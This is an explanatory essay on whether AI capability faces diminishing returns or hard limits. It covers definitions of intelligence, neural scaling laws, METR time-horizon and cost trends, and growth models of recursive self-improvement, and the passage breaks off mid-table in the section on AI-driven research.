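# Diminishing returns in intelligence, and whether Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit machine intelligence

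## Shrinking gains and absolute limits

Writers on artificial intelligence give two reasons for thinking that machine intelligence is limited. The first is that intelligence has diminishing returns, so each further unit of input (computing power, data, research effort or intelligence itself) adds less than the one before. The second comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms of a certain strength can neither prove nor disprove some statements of arithmetic. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later used this result to argue that human mathematicians can grasp truths that no machine can.

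Measurements can support or undermine the claim about diminishing returns. The claim that Gödel's theorems limit machine intelligence rests on a proof and on premises about the human mind, and no test score could settle it. Both claims are easy to muddle because "intelligence", "returns" and "limit" each have more than one meaning.

### Two definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn the phrase into a formula. An agent, written π, sends actions to an environment, written μ, which returns observations and a numerical reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, and Legg and Hutter stipulate that the total never exceeds 1. The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum:

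Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple environments count most. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude learner scores higher just by keeping a table of which actions brought rewards, since almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit.

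No agent can score above 1 on this scale, because rewards stop at 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. If a human scored 0.2 (nobody knows the real figure), no agent could be more than five times as intelligent by this measure. Gains also shrink, at least for an agent that masters environments in order of complexity, because the remaining weight falls towards zero. Both the limit and the shrinking gains follow from how the scale is defined, not from evidence about the world. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's justification for their weights, which appeals to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Other weights would change the size of the gains and could change the ranking of agents.

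François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, started from a different complaint. Success at a task may reveal little about the system that achieves it, because its developers can buy success with built-in knowledge or with enough training data. His example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one in its records. Given unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, and it would be useless at the next game. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skill. Schematically, each task contributes

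skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages these contributions over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value them. "Priors" are the relevant information that the system starts with. "Generalisation difficulty" is the share of a good solution that the simplest answer to the training examples does not already supply.

What counts as evidence depends on which definition is used. Suppose a company trains the same kind of system on ten times the data and it passes many more tests. Its success across tasks, which is roughly what people in the field mean by "capability", has gone up, but its efficiency in Chollet's sense may not have changed and may even have fallen. One person could correctly report that the system's intelligence has stalled, and another that it has risen sharply. Chollet also rejects the single absolute scale that Legg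 and Hutter want, since on his account every measure of intelligence is relative to some range of tasks. In 2019 he saw no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, but by 2026 he was conjecturing that the conversion rate does have an optimum, in posts that Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion.

### Returns on what?

"Diminishing returns in intelligence" can mean that adding computing power and data yields smaller and smaller gains in capability, that gains in capability help less and less in building better AI, or that they produce smaller and smaller results in the world. People often conflate these claims, but evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

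*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) models how capability depends on computing power in systems that learn to predict the next word or word fragment of a fixed body of text. In the model, the capability gained from an extra unit of raw computing power shrinks substantially. These are diminishing returns in the literal sense, but in discussions of AI scaling the phrase often has a second sense. According to the note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, returns on scale have always diminished, and people who announce diminishing returns mean that systems are doing worse than the established trend predicts.

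Using AI capability to build better AI also brings shrinking gains. Researchers find the easy improvements first, such as removing duplicated text from training data, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. But better AI can also do more of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) works out when the second effect outweighs the first. He holds the number of human researchers and the stock of computing hardware fixed, and finds that progress accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the research that AI can supply and the limit that the remaining human-only tasks impose. Progress can therefore speed up even as each new idea becomes harder to find. This acceleration, one version of what the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion in 1965, occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's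 simulations.

Smith observed in 2026 that AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics, while employment showed no large disruption and productivity growth was decent but unremarkable. One explanation he discusses is friction, such as slow governance. Another is that further gains in intelligence bring smaller and smaller benefits. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the second view for open-ended real-world domains, arguing on conceptual grounds that the more realistic the environment, the less sense it makes to think of intelligence as finding the one best outcome. The present state of the economy cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict a muted effect so far.

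A machine's capability can keep growing after a practical result has reached its maximum. More computing power has kept making chess programs stronger, but they have long been able to beat any human, and a cheap phone can now do it. Conversely, Smith points out that even if no single machine ever became much cleverer than a person, people could keep building data centres and running more copies, so the total amount of thinking would keep growing.

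### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

Shrinking gains do not imply a ceiling, which is a value that the output cannot exceed whatever the input. The natural logarithm, ln x, and the curve 1 − e^(−x), where e is about 2.718, both rise more and more slowly as x increases, but only the second has a ceiling, at 1.

| Input x | ln x | Added by one more unit | 1 − e^(−x) | Added by one more unit |
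|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.632 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 0.095 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 0.010 | short of 1 by less than 10^(−43) | less than 10^(−43) |

Both curves have diminishing returns, but only 1 − e^(−x) has a ceiling, at 1. The logarithm has no ceiling but rises very slowly. It passes 20 when x reaches about 485 million, and 40 when x reaches the square of that number. Because it has no ceiling, growth in x can make up for the shrinking gains. If x doubles every year, ln x rises by 0.693 every year, indefinitely. This matters for AI because developers of the leading systems have increased their computing power exponentially.

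It also matters for competition between developers. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that companies which scale up exponentially faster than others will eventually have little advantage in capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that paper, examines how far the conclusion generalises. Suppose two developers start with equal computing power, and one doubles it each year while the other quadruples it. If capability is the logarithm of computing power, the gap in capability grows from 6.9 after ten years to 13.9 after twenty. If capability has a ceiling, the gap must eventually close, because both developers approach the same maximum. For measures with no ceiling, Fogelson and colleagues prove (under a mild condition on the shape of the curve) that the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of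 the logarithm of computing power. That function grows far more slowly than the logarithm itself, so ordinary logarithmic returns do not close the gap.

Shrinking gains are therefore poor evidence for a ceiling, and evidence for a ceiling would still leave open how high it is. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus and that intelligence may not always convert into power, but denies that any of this places a limit near the human level. It points out that animal intelligence is also complicated and limited, yet humans far surpassed chimpanzees. That seems right as a reply to anyone who infers a human-level ceiling from the mere existence of limits, though it gives no positive reason to think that intelligence can go far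 beyond the human level.

### The scale can flatten the curve

Whether a series looks flat depends partly on the units. Suppose a system works through a task in steps, where each step succeeds or fails independently and one failure ruins the task. The last column below gives the number of steps a task can have for the system to finish it half the time.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in points | Error rate | Steps completed half the time |
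|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 10% | 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 1% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 0.1% | 693 |

When accuracy is already close to 100%, a tenfold fall in the error rate adds few percentage points but makes the feasible task about ten times longer. Fogelson and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain why the time horizon of AI systems (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes with a stated probability) can grow exponentially while accuracy slowly approaches 100%. In games, a player's strength relative to an opponent can likewise grow without limit, even though the win rate cannot exceed 100%. On the usual statistical model, a player who wins 90% of games is 9 times as strong as the opponent, one who wins 99% is 99 times as strong, and one who wins 99.9% is 999 times as strong.

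No scale is right for every purpose. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants each stretch to be correct, so further improvement has little value once accuracy nears 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job, so every cut in the error rate remains valuable. The choice of scale has to depend on the consequences of an error, and it would be cheating to pick the unbounded scale merely because it makes progress look better.

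Yearly gains on an exam must eventually shrink as scores approach 100%, however fast the models' abilities are improving. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) overlooks this when it treats shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, as a refutation of the intelligence explosion. It reports that yearly gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. These figures also reflect what spending achieved when humans directed the research, so they are weak evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research itself.

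*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this effect can be. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on tasks it has also timed humans doing, to compare yearly gains in success rates before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model. On tasks that take a human under a minute, gains fell from about 10 percentage points a year to roughly zero. On tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, they rose from 6 percentage points a year to 37. Someone who looked only at the short tasks would have concluded that progress had stopped, even though it had sped up on the longer ones.

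Meng and colleagues then fitted a Rasch model, in which a system's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve and depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty. One extra unit of ability lifts the chance from 50% to 73% in the middle of the curve, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% near the top. With a single ability that rises steadily, the model predicted gains of 2 points a year on the shortest tasks and 38.8 on those of 15 to 60 minutes, close to the actual gains. The apparent halt and the apparent acceleration therefore came mostly from where the tasks sat on the curve. On tasks of over four hours, however, systems gained 21 points a year, while the model predicted 12.9. Improvements in the software around the AI models may account for some of that difference.

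### Proofs that something cannot be done

Under diminishing returns, each further improvement takes more computing power, data or time. An impossibility proof sets a limit that no amount of these resources can overcome. This limit is deduced from premises rather than inferred from a trend, so it applies only where those premises hold.

Some of these limits apply to every reasoner. No mind or machine will write the square root of 2 as a fraction of whole numbers, because no such fraction exists. Chollet discusses an example closer to intelligence, the No Free Lunch theorem. Under this theorem, all optimisation methods, including human intelligence, perform equally well when their results are averaged evenly over every possible problem. One intelligence can still be better than another in the actual universe, because the problems that arise there are a special and orderly selection, while the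 theorem's average gives equal weight to all conceivable problems. The proof is sound but its premise doesn't fit this case, and it is worth checking for the same mismatch whenever somebody applies a theorem to minds.

A limit on machines alone would be much more striking, but establishing one requires both a theorem about machines and a separate argument that the limit does not apply to human minds. Limits on machines are usually stated in terms of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited time and memory. In Legg and Hutter's theory, for example, the agent with the highest possible score on their scale, which Hutter named AIXI, is not computable, so no Turing machine can be that agent. This does not show that humans are superior, because there is no reason to think that a human can be AIXI either.

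Lucas and Penrose claim that machines face a limit and that human minds are exempt from it. If humans shared the limit, machines could still overtake people at everything people can do. But a limit on machines alone would put at least one human ability, recognizing certain mathematical truths, permanently out of their reach, even if returns on computing power never diminished. Gödel's theorems supply the limit on machines, and the dispute is over whether human minds are exempt.

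## Returns to more computing power and data

Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the tokens that actually follow more probable. Researchers score the predictions by their loss, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 5% gives 3.0, so lower is better. The loss falls by less and less as developers add parameters, data and computing power, and this is the clearest measured case of diminishing returns in AI.

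### The loss curves

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in each input as long as the other inputs did not hold it back. For computing power C, divided in the best way between a bigger model and more training, they found

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

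where C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Under a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. Doubling the computing power here cuts the loss by 3.4%, and ten times the computing power cuts it by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computing power, about a million times, because (2^20)^(−0.05) = 1/2. Halving it again takes another factor of a million.

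Taken literally, the formula lets the loss fall all the way to zero. Kaplan and colleagues recognised that it could not, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which word follows "she was born in", however well they know English. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put this into the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

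N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample of text. Both terms shrink towards zero as the model and the data grow, but E stays constant. E is the irreducible error, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy (the inherent unpredictability) of natural text. The formula therefore implies a limit on performance, but only at predicting text, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E by extrapolating from models whose losses were all higher.

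The two teams also disagreed about how to use more computing power. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and advised increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the difference to Kaplan's team using the same training schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it was and helped tilt the advice towards bigger models. To test their own advice, they built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same computing budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but with four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. A fitted curve of diminishing returns describes one way of building models, and a better method can change the curve.

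### How much computing power halves the loss?

The figure of a million depends on leaving out the irreducible part of the loss, which more computing power and data can't remove. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and the irreducible part is 2.0, the total has fallen by only a sixth, but the reducible part has halved. A formula that omits the irreducible part reflects only the smaller change. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that this omission makes the estimated exponents much too low.

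Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 80 times the computing power, rather than a million times. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) lists published fits in which α is about 0.34, and in one of Hoffmann's three methods the best model size grows as C^0.46. Multiplying the two exponents shows that the reducible loss falls roughly as C^(−0.16). An 80-fold increase is still large, and each halving removes less loss than the last.

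Later work has made the details less certain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed Hoffmann's data and disputed the confidence intervals. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* objects that the formula often fits much worse than the alternatives and lacks theoretical support. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the exponents may not be universal and that the power-law form may be an artefact of how researchers fit the curves. Hoffmann's result implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, but that ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Companies now train small models on far more data than that because small models are cheaper to run.

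In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for these shrinking gains. They treat learning as working through a list of patterns, from a few very common ones to a long tail of rare ones. A bigger model or dataset gets further down the list, but each new pattern is rarer, so learning it lowers the average loss by less. On their account, Kaplan and Hoffmann were both right, each in conditions where a different resource was the bottleneck.

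Rare patterns cannot be the whole explanation, though. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* describes small networks trained on random walks between randomly connected points. Their loss followed a power law even though neither the walks nor the connections did. A power law fitted the effect of model size on loss with about a seventh of the squared error of the best exponential curve. Some of the diminishing returns may therefore come from how the networks learn rather than from the makeup of human language.

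### What a small fall in loss buys

Nobody buys a language model for its loss. What matters is what the model can do, and a small improvement in accuracy can make a large difference there. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the assumptions behind the earlier table of steps: each step succeeds or fails independently, and one uncorrected error ruins the task. A system that gets each step right with probability p then completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives

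t = ln s / ln p

With s = 0.5, this gives the table's figures of about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. For an 80% success rate, the lengths fall to about 22 and 223 steps. When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the half-success length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes that length about ten times greater.

The formula can also be used to calculate accuracy per step from the half-success length. If that length starts at one step and doubles every year, accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. The yearly gain in accuracy falls from 21 percentage points to 2, while task length keeps growing exponentially.

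Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models behave like this. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any error is a failure to carry out a known procedure.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of its runs right by turn 15. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen below half until turn 69, so its accuracy must have declined. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and found that the more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. Larger models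 still showed it, although very large models performed well with a long record free of errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

In another test the researchers looked for the longest sum that each model could do in one go at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. If steps were independent, these results would correspond to an accuracy per step of 99.81% for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would produce an eighteenfold difference in length.

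The formula assumes that errors are independent and uncorrected, so its predictions can be wrong in either direction. Self-conditioning makes tasks harder to finish than the formula predicts. In real work, people and AI agents also notice and repair mistakes, which makes long tasks easier. Sinha and colleagues did not count self-correction in their measure of success, and they regard doing well on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. The formula explains well why shrinking gains in accuracy need not mean shrinking gains in usefulness, but it is poor at predicting how long a job a particular system can do, and it can't be used to work out how much step accuracy improves with a given fall in loss.

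### Trends in measured capability

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that the time horizon of AI systems, the length of task they complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a little more than tripling each year. It measured a time horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update that uses much longer and more open-ended tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

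The estimates are quite uncertain, but not enough to cast doubt on the trend. When METR revised its tasks and testing software in January 2026, the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. In March METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to how it analysed the data as models solved more of the tasks, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 20% reduction is equivalent to little more than one month's progress.

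A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. Tasks that a program can mark automatically are the easiest both to train models on and to put in a test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks its models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both trends can be right if models have improved faster on checkable tasks than on messy ones.

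Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without extended reasoning gained 6 points a year. Individual scores are less certain than the trend. The 90% interval for o1-mini, 133.0 to 138.0, spans about four months of progress at the current rate, so the index cannot reliably rank models released close together.

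The longer record shows acceleration. Epoch AI dates a 90% increase in the index's growth rate to April 2024, and there may have been another increase since. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a METR review of Anthropic's internal data, published on 5 November. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in AI research. The estimate includes unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once and its rate otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot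 check the result.

### Flattening or rapid progress?

Both descriptions fit the same record. Suppose, for simplicity, that computing power is the only input, that it quadruples every year, and that the index rises by 14 points every year. Starting from one unit of computing power, the first 14 points take 3 extra units and the fifth 14 points take 768. The gain per extra unit of computing power has fallen by a factor of 256, while the gain per year has stayed the same. If the time horizon doubles every few months over the same period, progress on that measure looks exponential.

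The gain per unit of scale matters when deciding whether to pay for the next increase, but predicting what AI will do in three years requires the gain per year. That gain depends partly on whether the inputs can keep growing. Research spending has risen steeply, as noted earlier, and Tadepalli cites an estimate that staff numbers at AI laboratories have grown by about 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared. If that growth stopped, the part of the yearly gain that depends on it would stop too. The size of that part is unclear because better algorithms also raise the scores.

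Even Epoch's linear trend is less certain than it looks. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores, then removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models barely changed (the correlation was 0.998), but his results depended heavily on the distances between models, and his estimate of how fast prices fall dropped sharply under two of his three statistical treatments. Whether progress is linear also depends on those distances, which can change even when the ranking does not.

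A flat curve on a single benchmark is even weaker evidence of a slowdown. Gains on any test must shrink near the maximum score, and a test is only worth releasing while current models get much of it wrong, so scores rise and then level off however fast progress is. In Zhu's data, a model had scored within 5 percentage points of the ceiling on three benchmarks, and within 10 points on six. A flat curve therefore doesn't show that progress has slowed, but it is no evidence that progress is fast either. Showing that requires tests on which models can still improve a lot, which is why METR keeps adding longer tasks.

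### What a given capability costs

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent scaling is costly in a way that earlier scaling was not. A company pays to train a model once, but reasoning models owe much of their ability to the long chains of intermediate text they write before answering, and that text costs money every time the model is used. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepts this framework but thinks Ord underestimates how quickly the costs fall, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). If the price of a given capability drops tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today will cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI also cautions that models below some size may never be good general agents, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to do unusually well on benchmarks.

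*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) contains evidence for both Ord's and Denain's views. It uses prices collected from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5), and by a factor of 11.7 on a mathematics test (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for a software engineering test was a factor of 4.7, but it was based on so few models that the data were compatible with no fall at all. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score needs a hundred times more of it, the best score costs ten times as much. When the cost of the test was held fixed, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast. Holding cost fixed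 made much less difference on the other two tests.

Zhu finds a much slower fall, estimating that the price per token, adjusted for capability, dropped by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 and did not drop in the last seven months of that period. His estimates for the price per completed task range from a substantial fall to a substantial rise, and every interval includes zero. He concludes that the data do not establish a decline.

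These results conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues concentrate on models that offered the best score for their price, which reflects what a buyer gets by repeatedly switching to the best-value model, while Zhu estimates prices across the whole market. Zhu's per-task figures also rely on a single measurement, made in the summer of 2026, of how many tokens each model uses. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls thirteenfold a year, but Zhu's per-task figures cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, and he says his data cannot test it.

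Some of the fall in running costs comes from companies spending more on training instead. Tadepalli notes that they can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by using 10 to 100 times more computing power to train it. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for another part of the fall. After adjusting for hardware prices and looking only at models that anyone can download and run, Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold yearly reduction to better algorithms. It is still unclear whether completed work is getting cheaper overall, and Zhu thinks that finding out will require monthly counts of the tokens models use per task.

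## Returns to using intelligence to improve intelligence

So far people have done most of the research that makes AI better. As AI systems take over more of it, each improvement also makes them better at finding the next one. Progress could then speed up, or it could gradually stop if each improvement helps the research less than the one before.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He needed only one paragraph for the argument, which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes in full. It has four steps:

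1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 50 generations the latest machine is 117 times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), every machine still designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence has no ceiling, but doubling it takes more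 than 600 generations.

Good's argument therefore needs a premise about the size of the gains, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. In his 2012 wording, quoted by Yudkowsky, an increase of δ in the intelligence of certain systems yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Diminishing returns would make the thesis false, because extra intelligence in the designer would add less and less to the design. Thorstad (2022) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that even if the thesis is true, an explosion also requires the generations to follow one another quickly. A gain of 10% per century would satisfy the thesis without producing an explosion.

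Chalmers offered little support for this claim. He argued that a small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing important. Thorstad gives two replies, and both seem right. The first is that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The second is that the argument confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

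*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an undated essay, offers a better reason to expect large returns, which is that the effects of skill multiply in complex work. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, and who takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long to finish, and big projects have many more than two levels at which such differences multiply. But the essay also points out that AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for hardware to finish training runs, and greater intelligence does not shorten that wait. It leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research.

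Yudkowsky restated the issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves by applying its improved abilities to itself. He introduced the idea by analogy with a nuclear pile, where the reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. He set out three positions on the corresponding number for AI.

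On the first position, the "fizzle", returns are logarithmic. An AI that puts work w into improving itself gains log w, and adding this gain to its next effort brings the return to log(w + log w). If w is 1,000, the return rises from 6.908 to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. On the second position, AI joins a world economy in which clever people already reinvest their discoveries. That economy has grown roughly exponentially, so AI would raise the growth rate gradually. Yudkowsky argues for the third position, the explosion, from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder. People also could never use the proceeds of their inventions to get bigger or faster brains, as an AI could.

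Yudkowsky calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It is some evidence against a barrier to further gains just above our ancestors' abilities. It is much weaker evidence about how hard the next step would be for a designer rather than for natural selection.

### From returns to growth

A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns:

dI/dt = k·I^p

In the equation dI/dt = kI^p, I is the machine's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it improves, and k sets the pace. The exponent p measures the returns, since doubling I multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^p. I starts at 1, and k is 1.

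| p | Effect of doubling I on the rate of improvement | I at t = 1 | I at t = 1.9 | I at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | 2 times | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 4 | 400 | infinite since t = 2 |

With p = 0.5, the machine improves faster and faster in absolute terms, but its percentage growth keeps falling. Percentage growth is constant with p = 1, and with p = 1.5 it rises so quickly that the equation gives infinite intelligence at t = 2.

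In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten argued on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that the returns might be weaker than in any row of this table. Chess programs' ratings had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithmic performance grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, the rate of improvement is proportional to log I, and intelligence grows roughly as t log t, only slightly faster than a straight line. Starting from 2, I reaches about 23.5 at t = 10 and about 500 at t = 100. A machine that started at 1 would never improve, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

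Felten granted that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess. His evidence also depends on the rating scale. An advantage of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of the time at any level, so every 100 points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8. Linear growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in those odds. Felten's equation may apply if skill at designing machines grows like the rating, but not if it grows like the odds. The same problem affects I in general, because exponential growth in I is linear growth in log I.

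*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects infinite intelligence. The equation is meant to hold only until some limit takes over. For growth to approach infinity, the essay notes, the time needed to get from one AI to its improved successor must shrink towards zero. With p = 1.5, for example, the first doubling takes 0.59 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Each takes 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units. If designing, training and testing a new system always takes at least a month, say, growth can be extremely fast but cannot reach infinity at a finite date.

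In Yudkowsky's nuclear example, the growth rate depended on delay as well as on the neutron multiplication factor, k. The first pile, in Chicago in 1942, had k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If they had all come out at once, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

### When AI does the research

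Economists avoid some of the trouble with measuring intelligence by modelling the efficiency of software instead. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define efficiency, A, as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability. If a new method reaches that level with half the computing power, A has doubled. Their starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, the proportional growth rate of A is

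S^λ · A^(−β)

S is research effort. The exponent λ is usually at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β is positive when ideas get harder to find, in which case growth slows as A rises if S stays constant.

If AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and it rises over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1. The next table shows what happens each time A doubles when λ = 1.

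| β | r | Research effort needed to keep growth steady | Research effort that AI supplies | New growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
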